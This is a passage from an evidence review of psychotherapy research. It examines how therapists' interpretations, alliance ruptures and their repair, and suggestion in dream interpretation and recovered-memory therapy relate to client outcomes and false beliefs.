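The therapist in the infidelity case may have read the woman's feelings correctly. She was sad and enraged, and an affair was still only an inference from a glimpse of a car. She objected to the therapist's account of the cause, which attributed her distress to her thinking when she believed it was about her husband. Whoever was right, she wasn't getting to talk about him. In the six other sessions with many links, where the alliance was good, therapists and clients also disagreed about whether particular thoughts were true, and no rupture followed.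 Those clients had accepted the exercise, and such disagreement was part of it.

These results are statistically weak. The study had only four therapists, all new to cognitive therapy, and one session per client. The links weren't associated with outcome halfway through treatment. Castonguay and colleagues also tested whether links did more harm when the alliance was poor, and that result wasn't significant (p = 0.13). Therapists may also press harder because a client isn't improving. The transcripts are more convincing than the correlation because the researchers could see in them how each objection led to another round of persuasion.

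A therapist who insists on a wrong guess can do more damage than the guess did. Suppose the client in the funeral example says she was relieved, and her therapist replies that relief can be a way of not feeling anger. His first mistake was about her sister, but now he is questioning whether she knows what she feels. If she repeats more sharply that she isn't angry, he can point out that she sounds angry. By then she is angry at him, and he may take this as proof that he was right. She can argue for the rest of the session or give in. If she gives in, she has learned that correcting him doesn't work, and she may not try the next time, when he could be wrong about something more serious.

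He may be right that she is angry with her sister, but he doesn't have to persuade her that day, because the anger, if it is real, will probably come up again. In a study by Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), experts generally rated pointing out a client's patterns of thought or emotion as less effective during a rupture but effective in later sessions.

Safran and colleagues still list repeating the rationale for the treatment as a way to repair a rupture, which seems very similar to what failed in Castonguay's 1996 study. In the later version by Muran and colleagues, the therapist finds out what the client dislikes about the task before explaining its purpose. The therapists in Castonguay's low-alliance sessions generally explained the rationale without first asking what the client disliked.

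### What the studies of repair compared

Safran and colleagues pooled three studies with 148 patients and found a correlation of 0.24 between repair and good outcome (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.39). In all three, researchers identified repair by a fall and recovery in patients' alliance ratings. In one, a fall of at least a point counted as a rupture, and a return to within a quarter of a point of the old score in three to five sessions counted as a repair. Only the smallest study, with 25 patients, was statistically significant on its own. The analysis compared the outcomes of patients with and without such an episode, and those without one could include both patients whose alliance fell and didn't recover and patients whose alliance never fell.

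The same team published a larger analysis in 2018, with 11 studies and 1,314 patients, and found a correlation of 0.29 (0.10 to 0.47). *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019), a book chapter with the same title as the earlier paper, describes the comparison as one between patients with repaired ruptures and patients with unrepaired ones. Drug and Alcohol Findings' summary for practitioners, *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018), describes the second group as having unresolved ruptures or none. If the chapter's description is right, the comparison can't show that having a rupture helped anyone, because every patient in it had one.

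It also cannot show that the repair caused the better outcome. As in the studies of empathy, a client who is recovering for other reasons may rate her therapist more highly. Repair also takes time, so if a client quits the week after a rupture, researchers will count it as unrepaired, and she will have missed the rest of her treatment. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from who stayed.

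Training studies are a better test of cause, because if repair helps, teaching therapists to do it should help their patients. In the 2011 paper, the benefit over comparison groups was small (r = 0.15, seven studies). In the later analysis it was 0.11 across six studies, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.30, so there may be no benefit. Two small trials in the 2011 paper tested a cognitive therapy that included training in handling ruptures. It did much better than a waiting list (r = 0.54), as most treatments for depression would. Its advantage over ordinary cognitive therapy was 0.19, which could easily have been chance with 11 patients in each group. These results make the case for repair weaker than the correlation of 0.29 suggests, but they don't show that repair fails to help, because the training may not have changed how therapists responded to ruptures.

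Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, were the first to pool the evidence on whether ruptures go with worse results. They found a correlation of −0.21 between ruptures and outcomes, from four studies with 301 clients. Another 23 studies met their other criteria but didn't report the figure they needed. Results from the four studies were mixed. In one, of young people with borderline personality disorder, more ruptures late in treatment went with worse symptoms but better social functioning. Babl and colleagues could not examine repair, and they warn that clients who are doing badly may have more ruptures as a result.

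There is even less evidence about ruptures and their repair in young people's therapy. A review, *Alliance Rupture–Repair and Treatment Outcome in Youth Psychotherapy* (Bengardi, Eubanks and Cirasola, 2025), found only six studies, none of children under 11. They generally linked repair with better outcomes and fewer dropouts, but two of them followed a single patient each. One of the more informative studies looked at 35 depressed adolescents. The 14 who dropped out because they were dissatisfied had more ruptures, and more unresolved ones, than the 14 who completed treatment. Another seven left early because they felt they had got what they needed, and their sessions looked much like those of the completers. Leaving therapy early is therefore not a reliable sign that something went wrong.

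### Kohut's claim that failure can help

The idea that a patient can gain from being misunderstood owes much to Heinz Kohut, the psychoanalyst who founded self psychology. He developed it over many years, through his posthumous book *How Does Analysis Cure?* (1984). Kohut believed that small children depend on their parents to calm them and confirm their worth. No parent does this perfectly. When a usually responsive parent falls short in a small way, the child has to manage a little of the calming alone, and after many such occasions the child can do it without the parent. Kohut called these bearable disappointments optimal frustration. He thought that severe or constant failures instead leave the child more fragile.

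Kohut thought that psychoanalysis could restart the process in adults. In his account, the patient comes to rely on the analyst's understanding. Eventually the analyst gets something wrong, and the patient turns cold or angry. If the analyst recognises his own part in this and they work out together why it hurt so much, the bond recovers, and the patient is slightly better able to bear not being understood. Kohut called these lapses empathic failures, a term Safran and colleagues list among the ideas that overlap with rupture.

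Muran and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the American psychologist Ed Tronick, who found that parents and infants can be out of step as much as 70% of the time. He argued that repairing these mismatches builds resilience. If lapses are also that common in therapy, therapists don't need to cause them on purpose.

However, Kohut's account is reassuring at most about misreadings that clients notice. A client who feels misunderstood may protest or turn cold, which shows the therapist that something needs repair. But if the client has come to believe a wrong interpretation, they won't feel misunderstood, so nothing will prompt a repair.

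To support even that much, a study would have to show that clients with repaired ruptures do better than clients who had none. One study in the youth review, Luebcke (2020), made this comparison. It followed 5,640 American military adolescents in counselling for problems related to their own or a parent's substance abuse. The adolescents rated each session, and a drop of a point counted as a rupture and a rise of a point as a repair. Those with repaired ruptures improved more in well-being than those with unrepaired ones (d = 0.27, where d is the difference in standard deviations), but only barely more than those with no rupture (d = 0.083). If scores followed a bell curve, the average client with a repaired rupture would have improved more than 61% of the clients with unrepaired ruptures and 53% of those with none, where 50% would mean no difference.

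Even that small advantage may not be real. Clients who stay in counselling longer have more time to improve, and their ratings have more time to dip and recover. Some of the adolescents with no recorded rupture may also have given the same polite rating every week while keeping their complaints to themselves. If so, the repaired group did slightly better than a mixture of satisfied and dissatisfied clients, which is not the comparison needed to test Kohut's claim.

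Repair probably limits the harm of a rupture, but there is little evidence so far that the average client benefits from having had one. Kohut might reply that a well-being questionnaire doesn't measure how well someone bears being misunderstood, and that a small average gain could hide large gains for a few people. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, propose matching treatment to how a patient tends to face ruptures in relationships. Therapy would centre on repair for some patients and omit it for others. Nobody has yet tested the scheme. Liz would be an obvious candidate for therapy centred on repair, since she went along with domineering men without saying what she wanted. That habit also made her unlikely to start a repair herself, and hers began only because her therapist noticed that he was asking too many questions.

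## Trials of therapists' interpretations

Castonguay and colleagues counted how often cognitive therapists linked one part of a client's inner life to another, but didn't score whether the links were right. To find out whether wrong interpretations do more harm than right ones, researchers need a way to judge accuracy that doesn't depend on the therapist's opinion or on what the client already recognises in herself.

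### Accuracy and the core conflict

In 1988 Paul Crits-Christoph, Andrew Cooper and Lester Luborsky published a study that relied on trained judges instead. Luborsky had developed a method for describing a patient's core conflict, the pattern that recurs in her dealings with other people. The method assumes that people show one central theme in most of their relationships, including the one with their therapist (Tallberg, Ulberg et al., 2020, *Core conflictual relationship theme*). Judges read the stories a patient tells about other people and look for what she wants from them, how they respond, and what she then does or feels. Scoring a single session takes a judge one and a half to three hours (Luborsky and Crits-Christoph, 1998, *Understanding Transference*).

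*A Systematic Review of the Association Between Interpretations and Immediate, Intermediate, and Distal Outcomes* (Zilcha-Mano, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such a pattern, a composite of real cases. A woman wants support from her partner and a friend but feels they are too busy with themselves to notice. She decides there is no point in trying and withdraws, feeling lonely. If judges had found this pattern in her stories, a remark that she longs for support and expects people to ignore her would score as accurate.

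The 1988 study included 43 patients and 28 therapists. Treatment lasted 53.5 sessions on average, and judges scored interpretations from two early sessions. Patients improved more when therapists were more accurate about what the patients wanted and how others responded to them. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues report that accuracy correlated 0.44 with gains in general adjustment and 0.38 with the benefits patients and therapists perceived from treatment. Accuracy was thus associated with roughly 14% to 19% of the variation in outcome, far more than in the studies Elliott and colleagues pooled, where therapists mostly predicted clients' answers to a questionnaire.

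Accuracy about the patient's own response did not predict outcome (correlations of 0.07 and 0.16). This part of the pattern includes feelings such as anger, so it is the closest to a remark like "You're furious with her." But the contrast with the 0.44 correlation is uncertain because there were only 43 patients. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.16 to 0.65 around 0.44 and from −0.24 to 0.36 around 0.07.

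A low score also doesn't mean that an interpretation was false. If the lonely woman's therapist tells her that she is nervous about a job interview, he may be right, but the remark will score low because it has little to do with her core conflict. The study compared interpretations that addressed a patient's core conflict with interpretations that did not, and some of the latter were probably true.

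The patients might not have agreed with the judges, or given consistent ratings themselves. Luborsky and Crits-Christoph had 16 outpatients rate how typical each of 18 wishes was of their relationships. They also told ten stories about real encounters and rated which wishes were present in each. The two sets of ratings agreed significantly for only two of the 18 wishes. This is a fair reason to use judges, but the judges also had to rely on the stories patients chose to tell.

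Accurate interpretations are supposed to help patients by increasing their insight. Luborsky and Crits-Christoph found no overall gain in self-understanding among the same 43 patients between the third and fifth sessions, and the changes that did occur didn't predict outcome. They point out that two sessions is a short time to look for change. Still, accurate interpretations may not have caused the improvement, since patients who are less ill may also tell clearer stories.

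A good alliance may also make a therapist more accurate. *Strengths and Limits of Psychodynamic Intervention Rating Scale (PIRS)* (2025) describes a study of 15 patients in which Junod and colleagues compared the patients' defences (their ways of avoiding painful feelings) with the defences their therapists addressed. When the alliance was poor, therapists tended to treat the defences as more immature than they were.

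One way around this problem is to compare different interpretations given to the same patient. George Silberschatz and colleagues did so in 1986 with three patients, and Zilcha-Mano and colleagues include the results in their review. All three patients became more emotionally involved in what they were saying after interpretations that fitted them better (correlations of 0.54, 0.28 and 0.25). One of the three nevertheless had a poor outcome, so accurate interpretations can increase a patient's emotional involvement during a session without helping them much in the long run.

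Later findings are mixed. Antunes-Alves, Vukovic and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the effects of therapist accuracy in cognitive behavioural therapy for depression*, write that accuracy has generally gone with better outcomes or a better alliance in psychodynamic therapy, but they cite one exception. In their own study of 43 depressed people in cognitive therapy, the match between therapist and patient did not predict how depressed the patients were afterwards. But their measure of this match was crude because it compared only amounts. If a patient voiced four distorted thoughts and the therapist addressed distorted thoughts about four times, the match was good, even if the therapist had picked the wrong ones.

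### Frequency and hostile exchanges

Other researchers have counted interpretations without checking whether they were true. Many have focused on transference interpretations, which link a patient's feelings toward the therapist to a wider pattern in their relationships. In another example from Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, a patient who has been talking in detail suddenly goes quiet. Her therapist wonders aloud whether it has to do with him looking at the clock just before. "Don't know. Maybe," she says. He suggests she thought he wasn't interested in her, and she says she was really offended. He apologises, then suggests she felt unimportant, as she used to with her father.

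William Piper and colleagues studied 64 patients and eight therapists in 1991. The larger the share of transference interpretations, the worse patients and therapists rated the alliance (correlations of −0.21 to −0.33), and the more symptoms and difficulties patients reported at the end of therapy (0.34). Three other outcome measures showed no significant link. The bad results were concentrated among patients with a history of good relationships. In a 1999 study of 29 patients, Mary Beth Connolly and colleagues instead found that frequent transference interpretations went with poor outcomes among those who got on badly with other people.

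*Therapist Interpretation, Patient–Therapist Interpersonal Process, and Outcome in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy* (Schut, Castonguay and colleagues, 2005) looked at how therapists and patients spoke to each other around an interpretation. The 14 patients had avoidant personality disorder, a lasting tendency to avoid people for fear of criticism or rejection. One team of judges classified everything the therapist said in an early session with each patient. Another team coded both people's speech, roughly sentence by sentence, for warmth and hostility. Hostile speech included belittling or blaming by the therapist and sulking by the patient. Neither team knew how the patients had fared.

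The therapists made about 25 interpretations per session. The number of interpretations was unrelated to outcome, but when they made up a higher share of what the therapist said, patients ended treatment with more symptoms of the disorder (0.62) and functioned less well overall (−0.50). These patients' therapists were also more hostile while interpreting (0.70), and the patients responded with less warmth (−0.54).

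Only 2.1% of what therapists said while interpreting was hostile, perhaps a sentence or two per session. The amount varied so much between patients that a few tense sessions probably accounted for most of it. In a sample of 14, two or three such sessions could produce strong correlations. Schut and colleagues also ran many tests and counted results as significant at p < 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. In one unexpected result, patients whose therapists had been warmer just before interpreting ended up more anxious and depressed.

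Earlier work by William Henry, Thomas Schacht and Hans Strupp gives more reason to take the hostility seriously. According to Schut and colleagues, the three researchers compared good and bad outcomes among patients of the same therapists and found more hostile and controlling exchanges in the cases with bad outcomes. In a later study, patients of more hostile therapists made more self-blaming remarks during sessions. These patients may have been picking up their therapists' view of them, but they may also have blamed themselves before therapy began and been harder to treat.

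All these studies have a problem with cause and effect, because therapists may interpret more when therapy is already going badly. If a patient goes cold, her therapist may offer an interpretation to explain the coldness. Schut and colleagues found some support for this in their data. When interpretations made up a larger share of the therapist's remarks, both the therapist and the patient had been more hostile just before them (0.59 and 0.60). Zilcha-Mano and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Piper's results, that patients with strong negative feelings toward the therapist both rated the alliance lower and prompted more transference interpretations. Conversely, if therapists save their interpretations for patients who seem ready for them, interpretation will look more helpful than it is.

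Interpretations can be both a response to trouble in therapy and a cause of more. In 1999 Piper's group looked at sessions from patients who had dropped out early. Typically, a patient complained that the therapist kept returning to painful feelings. The therapist treated the complaint as a sign of her feelings about him, and she disagreed or fell silent. He kept interpreting until they were arguing, and he often became sarcastic or condescending. At the end he encouraged her to continue therapy, and she agreed to come back but never did. The patients' agreement to return is a good example of deference, though the group described these exchanges informally and didn't measure them.

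### The Norwegian trial

Researchers can avoid reverse causation by randomly assigning patients to receive interpretations or not. Høglend and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy*, did this with 100 patients in Norway who had depression, anxiety, personality disorders or relationship problems. On average, their main problem had lasted about nine years. All were offered a year of weekly psychodynamic therapy, with a moderate number of transference interpretations (one to three per session) for 52 patients and none for the other 48. The patients didn't know which technique was under study.

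The same seven therapists treated both groups, after training for up to four years so that they could give either treatment with equal ease. The paper illustrates the difference with a patient who reports having had a headache since the last session and says that a colleague isn't doing her share of the work. In the comparison group, the therapist might tell the patient that she feels exploited and that her headache builds up because she can't say so to the colleague. In the transference group, the therapist might ask whether she also feels that he isn't doing his share.

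Both remarks attribute to her a feeling that she hasn't mentioned. The trial therefore compared two mixtures of emotional interpretation, although Zilcha-Mano and colleagues describe it as a comparison of treatment with and without interpretations. Raters who listened to 447 recorded sessions confirmed that both groups received a mixture. On a scale from 0 to 20, work on the relationship with the therapist scored 8.1 in the transference group and 0.9 in the comparison group, while work on the patient's other relationships scored 12.0 and 13.5.

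Both groups improved substantially, and they did not differ significantly on any of the four outcome measures. Four patients, all from the comparison group, dropped out before the fifteenth session. Four dropouts are too few to show that transference interpretations keep people in therapy, but there was no sign that the interpretations made patients leave.

Before treatment, clinicians rated each patient's lifelong pattern of relationships, including whether she had ever had a stable and mutual one. Among the 44 patients with poor histories, those who received transference interpretations scored 3.2 points higher at the end of treatment than those in the comparison group on clinicians' 100-point ratings of psychological functioning, a moderate effect (d = 0.54). Five of them made a clinically significant recovery on both of the trial's main measures, compared with none in the comparison group.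 Høglend and colleagues had expected the interpretations to suit patients with good histories, who would presumably tolerate them better. Among the 55 patients with better histories, the comparison group did slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant.

This finding is less secure than the overall result. The 3.2-point difference had a p-value of 0.08, which was significant only under the 0.10 threshold the team had chosen for its subgroup analyses. The team had expected in advance that relationship history might matter, but had predicted the opposite effect. Personality disorder, the other characteristic selected in advance, made no detectable difference. The team also excluded from the analysis one patient who turned out to be misusing sedatives and painkillers and had extreme scores on three measures.

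It also matters who did the rating, because patients' histories made a significant difference to the effect of transference interpretations only on the two measures that clinicians filled in. These clinicians were the trial's own therapists, rating one another's patients. They weren't told which treatment a patient had received, but some had heard recordings of the patient's sessions, and the team accepts that they may occasionally have known. They had also spent years learning to make transference interpretations, and might have valued the kind of change they are meant to bring about. However, the recovery rate among patients with poor histories was more than twice as high in the transference group on all four measures, including the two that patients filled in themselves.

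The team saw every patient again one year and three years after treatment. Patients with good histories still did about equally well in both groups. Among those with poor histories, the transference group was 3.0 points ahead after one year and 2.2 points ahead after three, though the last difference could have been due to chance. Over the whole period, the benefit for these patients remained significant on the clinicians' ratings but not on patients' own reports of their relationship problems. The gap between the groups may have narrowed because 42% of the patients with poor histories in the comparison group had gone back into psychotherapy since treatment ended, compared with 20% in the transference group.

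The trial doesn't contradict Piper's results, because its therapists made few transference interpretations. An earlier, non-randomised study by Høglend's group compared high and low doses in 43 patients and found that those with good relationships did worse at a high dose. Connolly's results are harder to reconcile with the trial, because in her study it was people with poor relationships who did badly. Glen Gabbard and colleagues followed three patients with borderline personality disorder and found that transference interpretations sometimes markedly improved how well a patient worked with the therapist and sometimes markedly worsened it. This suggests that both Connolly's results and the trial's could be right.

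Nobody knows why patients with poor relationship histories would benefit. Perhaps someone who has never had a stable relationship has had few chances to discuss how she and another person affect each other. But the trial didn't measure whether the interpretations were accurate, so it can't show that patients benefited from learning something true. They may have benefited from the therapist's willingness to talk about himself, or from a persuasive explanation of their troubles.

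### The balance of benefit and harm

Zilcha-Mano and colleagues reviewed 18 samples totaling 1,011 patients. The studies were too few and too different to pool, so they scored each association between interpretations and treatment results as positive, neutral or negative.

| When researchers measured the result | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the session | 10 | 6 | 4 |
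| After the session | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| At the end of treatment | 9 | 19 | 3 |

Most findings at the end of treatment were neutral, and positive ones outnumbered negative ones by three to one. But this count doesn't reflect how large or certain each effect was. Seven of the 19 neutral scores came from one study. One of the positive scores was for a correlation of 0.55 among eight patients, which wasn't statistically significant. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* (2020), an earlier review, also found both positive and negative correlations between what therapists said and patients' symptoms.

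The reviewers noticed that interpretations were associated with a worse alliance during a session but usually with a better one afterwards. The strain may pass once patients have had time to think about what the therapist said. However, the evidence of strain came from observers coding the conversation, while two of the three favourable results came from patients' ratings. Patients would produce the same pattern if they reacted badly to an interpretation but then rated the session highly out of politeness.

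Interpretations may not be necessary for insight. In 18 sessions that Clara Hill and colleagues analysed in 2020, patients gained no more insight after an interpretation than after an open question inviting them to think about what a feeling or action meant. They also became slightly more cooperative after the questions, though this could have been chance. A therapist can ask an open question, such as "What was it like that she didn't come?", without first guessing what the patient felt.

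Clients seem to like interpretations. In one small study, clients rated them the second most helpful thing therapists did, after talking about themselves. The reviewers advise therapists to put accuracy before frequency and to watch whether a client rejects an interpretation, accepts it passively or makes it their own. They also suggest offering interpretations mid-session, because at the end there is no time to discuss them, but all three counsellors in Rennie's case studies did the opposite.

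### From a pattern to "you feel angry"

Most of the interpretations in these studies were more elaborate than "You're furious with her." They tended to describe a pattern, such as wanting support and withdrawing when it doesn't come, and the therapist could base them on many stories. But Schut and colleagues' definition also included remarks that only suggested a feeling, if they went beyond what the patient had said and was aware of. It would have included the therapist's remark in the funeral example.

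The interpretation in the funeral example would also have been riskier than some transference interpretations. When a therapist suggests that his glance at the clock hurt a patient, she can compare his guess with something they both experienced a minute ago. The therapist in the funeral example never saw the sisters together. His guess rests on one fact and on his idea of how people feel about absent relatives.

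No trial has randomly assigned clients to hear right or wrong statements about their feelings, so the evidence that wrong ones worsen outcomes is indirect. The most encouraging correlations are for accuracy, but they mainly concern interpretations of what patients want from others and how others respond, and they can't separate a false interpretation from a true but unimportant one. One to three transference interpretations per session did no detectable harm on average when very experienced therapists gave them, and the evidence against giving more is correlational. Joyce and Piper (1993) concluded that transference interpretations can work in short-term therapy if therapists use them judiciously and base them on a careful account of the patient's difficulty.

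The evidence on therapists' manner is statistically the weakest, but it fits the transcripts of cognitive therapy in which therapists argued with their clients. It may also be the most useful to a therapist, because he can hear himself becoming sharp with a client and stop interpreting until they are on better terms. He can't tell during a session whether judges would score his guess as accurate, and he may not know how many interpretations are too many for her.

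## False beliefs suggested by dream interpretation and memory therapy

Some studies of interpretation linked accuracy with improvement, but a patient's recovery doesn't prove that her therapist read her correctly. The British psychoanalyst Edward Glover gave a reason in *The therapeutic effect of inexact interpretation* (1931). His colleagues had recently described kinds of unconscious fantasy that earlier analysts knew nothing about. If these discoveries mattered, earlier patients had recovered even though their analysts' interpretations had missed something essential, and Glover wanted to know how.

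Glover argued that a slightly wrong interpretation can take the place of a symptom. It is close enough to the source of the patient's anxiety for her to adopt it, but it lets her avoid facing the source itself. She feels better and becomes harder to help further. On this account, "You're furious with your sister" might comfort a client who was really furious with her dead father, since a sister is easier to be angry with. Glover thought a wildly wrong interpretation would have little effect unless the analyst's authority made the patient accept it.

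Glover argued from theory and measured nothing. But if he was right that false explanations can bring relief, feeling better after an explanation is poor evidence that it is true.

### Freud and Grünbaum on a patient's agreement

Sigmund Freud had argued the opposite in a 1917 lecture: an interpretation resolves a patient's conflicts only if it matches something real in her. In *Constructions in Analysis* (1937), he answered critics who said that analysts treated both a patient's "yes" and her "no" as proof that they were right. Freud replied that neither answer is strong evidence. A patient may say "yes" just to end the discussion, so her agreement has value only if she then produces new memories that fit the interpretation. A "no" usually means that the interpretation is incomplete. Freud put more trust in indirect signs, such as a patient remarking that she had never thought of that.

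This is more careful than the critics acknowledged, though it leaves few replies that would clearly count against the analyst. Freud also admitted that patients often never remembered the childhood event their analyst had inferred. He wrote that a firm conviction that it happened had the same therapeutic effect as a memory. He counted this adoption of the analyst's account as a success, and he thought critics had greatly exaggerated the danger of leading patients astray by suggestion.

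The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). A patient learns from her analyst's questions, and from what interests him, which kinds of memory he is hoping for. The new memories that Freud treated as confirmation may therefore come from the theory they are supposed to confirm. Freud's 1917 argument would have solved this problem if patients could be cured only by true interpretations. But patients also recover without treatment, or in therapies whose explanations contradict Freud's.

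If Grünbaum is right, the interpretations may still be true, since a patient would also agree with a true one, but therapy sessions are a bad place to find out. He wanted researchers to test Freud's claims elsewhere. They could test, for example, whether an interpretation can make people believe something about themselves that they had previously denied.

### The dream experiment

Mazzoni, Malvagia and colleagues (1999) ran such a test in *Dream interpretation and false beliefs*. They chose participants who, when first questioned, denied having had certain mildly traumatic experiences before the age of three, such as being lost for a long time or feeling abandoned by their parents. Each participant then took a recent dream to a clinician, who interpreted it as a sign of one of these experiences. The session lasted only about 30 minutes, according to PsyBlog's *Dream Interpretation*. Afterwards,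 the participants again rated how confident they were that the experience had happened to them.

The researchers had chosen the conclusion in advance, so the dream could be about almost anything. Following their script, the clinician asked what the participant made of the dream, commented on its details, and then worked towards the planned interpretation. If the participant couldn't remember the event, the clinician said that people often bury unpleasant early memories, which can then show up in dreams.

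Most participants became more confident that the event had happened. In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Brewin and Andrews (2016) report the change in two closely related experiments that used a scale from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). In one, with 44 students, belief rose by 2.26 points after the suggestion and fell by 0.16 in a control group. In the other, with 63 students, it rose by 1.15 points and fell by 0.47 among controls.

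A two-point rise is large for a half-hour conversation, but its meaning depends on where the person started. A student who moves from 2 to 4 has become less sure that the event didn't happen, but she still thinks it probably didn't.

In *Changing Beliefs and Memories Through Dream Interpretation* (Mazzoni and Loftus, 1999), the clinician suggested that students had experienced events such as being harassed by a bully before the age of three. About half of the students who responded also described concrete memories. Adults remember very little from before that age, so most of these memories were probably new.

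Some of the students may really have got lost at the age of two, so these results don't prove that any particular student was wrong. The comparison with the control group shows only that the interpretation raised belief, whether or not the event had happened. Mazzoni and Memon later used an event that could not have happened, a medical procedure that doctors in the country had never performed. After students imagined it, their confidence that it had happened to them rose by less than half a point. That experiment involved no clinician and no dream, so it doesn't show how much a clinician could have raised their confidence.

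The students' response was understandable too. They had no memories from that age to weigh against the opinion of a clinician who seemed to know about dreams. Someone in that position might reasonably raise her estimate, just as she might believe a doctor who found an old fracture on an X-ray, though she would be mistaken to trust dream interpretation.

### Memories recovered in therapy

Psychologists argued bitterly in the 1990s about whether therapists were also giving their clients false memories, but of far more serious events. Some therapists believed that people can repress childhood abuse, losing all awareness of it for years, and that recovering the memory would help them. Critics thought that the therapy itself had created many of the recovered memories. By the end of the decade, several former patients had successfully sued their therapists.

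*Reports of Recovered Memories of Abuse in Therapy* (Patihis and Pendergrast, 2019) describes a 2017 survey of how common such memories were among ordinary Americans. The researchers recruited 2,326 adults through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They advertised the survey as being about "Life Experiences" to avoid attracting people with a special interest in repressed memories. Of the 1,082 who had been in therapy, 20% said their therapist had discussed the possibility that they had been abused as children and had repressed the memory. About 11% said that during therapy they had come to remember abuse they had no memory of before.

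| Did the therapist discuss repressed abuse? | Clients | Clients who recovered a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 217 | 101 (46.5%) |
| No | 833 | 19 (2.3%) |

Clients whose therapists had raised the possibility were about 20 times as likely to report a recovered memory. Dodier, Patihis and Payoux (2019), in *Reports of Recovered Memories of Childhood Abuse in Therapy in France*, found the same association in a French survey.

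Of the 122 Americans who had recovered memories, 93% still believed them, and 43% had cut off contact with relatives because of the memories. About half of that 43% had not resumed any contact.

The survey can't show that therapists caused the memories. A client who has begun to have disturbing images may bring up repression herself, and a therapist who has good reasons to suspect abuse may ask about it. Participants were also recalling therapy from an average of about 16 years earlier. Someone who recovered a memory has a strong reason to remember the conversation before it, while someone who dismissed the same suggestion may have forgotten it. Such forgetting would exaggerate the gap, though it is unlikely to account for a twentyfold difference by itself. Patihis and Pendergrast also note that they couldn't tell which memories were true.

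A larger difficulty is that participants and researchers may mean different things by a recovered memory. In *Repressed memories and the body keeps the score*, Anderson, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked about half of their 1,581 American participants whether they had ever recovered a memory of childhood abuse that they previously had no memory of, a question worded very similarly to Patihis and Pendergrast's. Of those asked, 113 said yes. When the researchers asked what they meant, 61 (54%) said they had always remembered the events, and most of these 61 had come to see the events as abuse only later. Another 31 had known about the abuse without remembering it, and the remaining 21 had neither known about it nor remembered it.

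If a similar share of the people in the 2017 survey misunderstood the question, more than half of the memories it counted as recovered would not be recovered memories. In Anderson and colleagues' whole sample, 57 people said they had recovered memories of abuse they had known nothing about. Only six of them, or 0.4% of the sample, did so in therapy, compared with 5% in the earlier survey. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Patihis and Pendergrast included memories that came to people outside sessions while they were in therapy. Still, their extrapolation to nine million Americans deserves little weight.

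### The case that researchers have overstated the danger

Some recovered memories are accurate. In *Recovered memories of abuse among therapy patients* (1995), a survey of American psychologists, about half said that at least one of their patients had found outside evidence that the abuse had happened. About 21% had concluded that at least one patient's memory was false. These are percentages of therapists, not memories, so they can't show what share of recovered memories were true. The therapists also judged for themselves what counted as evidence.

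In *Reports of Recovered Memories in Therapy, Informed Consent, and Generalizability*, Patihis and Pendergrast respond to Gail Goodman and two colleagues, who criticised the 2017 survey. Goodman and her colleagues argued that people can remember traumatic events accurately and that some memories come back only with a reminder. They also argued that therapists who never ask about childhood trauma may do more harm than those who occasionally create a false memory. Their evidence included a study by Linda Williams (1994), who interviewed women with documented histories of childhood abuse and found that 38% did not report the documented abuse. Patihis and Pendergrast reply that some of the women may have been embarrassed, and others may have been too young at the time to remember or may simply have forgotten. None of these explanations requires repression, but if a woman can forget abuse in the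 ordinary way, a reminder in therapy could still bring back a true memory.

Brewin and Andrews make a different criticism, that the experiments on false memory are weaker than textbooks suggest. They distinguish three things that people easily confuse: believing that an event happened; having some recollection of it, such as a mental picture; and trusting that the recollection is real. In a Dutch experiment, about two-thirds of participants seemed to say that they remembered nonexistent footage of a politician's assassination. More detailed questions showed that 80% of these answers expressed a belief that they had seen it, without any recollection.

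In the most persuasive type of experiment, researchers tell participants that their relatives have confirmed a childhood event. Brewin and Andrews found that, on average, 47% of participants developed some recollection of the event, but only 15% had what was likely a full memory. Simply imagining an event usually raised belief by a point or less on the eight-point scale, and the average participant still thought it probably hadn't happened.

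The argument has since moved to one of the best-known experiments, in which Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell persuaded some adults that they had once been lost in a shopping mall as children. Murphy and colleagues repeated it in 2023 and concluded that 35% of participants had developed a false belief or memory. Andrews and Brewin reanalysed the data and found false memories in only 4%, partly because half of the reports could have come from real occasions. *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) presents their case to general readers and notes that Harvey Weinstein's lawyers had used research of this kind to question women's allegations against him. *Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply to the reanalysis, rejects the 4% figure on the grounds that people reconstruct their memories. On that view, someone who borrows details from a real shopping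 trip can still have a false memory of being lost.

This dispute is mostly about how vivid and complete a memory must be to count. A client can adopt an emotional interpretation such as "You're furious with her" just by believing a statement about herself, without picturing a scene that never happened. In these experiments, belief was easier to change than recollection. The critics' point about the size of the effect still applies, however, because most participants ended up less certain without being convinced.

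### What makes a suggestion convincing

Though sceptical, Brewin and Andrews think that a minority of people can develop compelling false memories. They end *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* by warning about situations in which a trusted person repeatedly makes an event seem plausible while encouraging the client to form a recollection of it. Therapy can easily create these conditions, but the experiments provide better evidence for some of them than for others.

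The best evidence concerns the effect of giving people a plausible story. Scoboria and colleagues, whose work Brewin and Andrews review, suggested to 56 students that they might have had a bone-density screening as children. Telling students that such screenings had been common barely changed their belief that they had had one (a rise of 0.11 points). When the researchers also gave a reason for the screenings, belief rose by 2.17 points. Recollection hardly changed in either group. In another experiment, Mazzoni and colleagues tried to persuade students that they had witnessed a demonic possession as small children. This worked only when the information the researchers gave was about the students' own culture.

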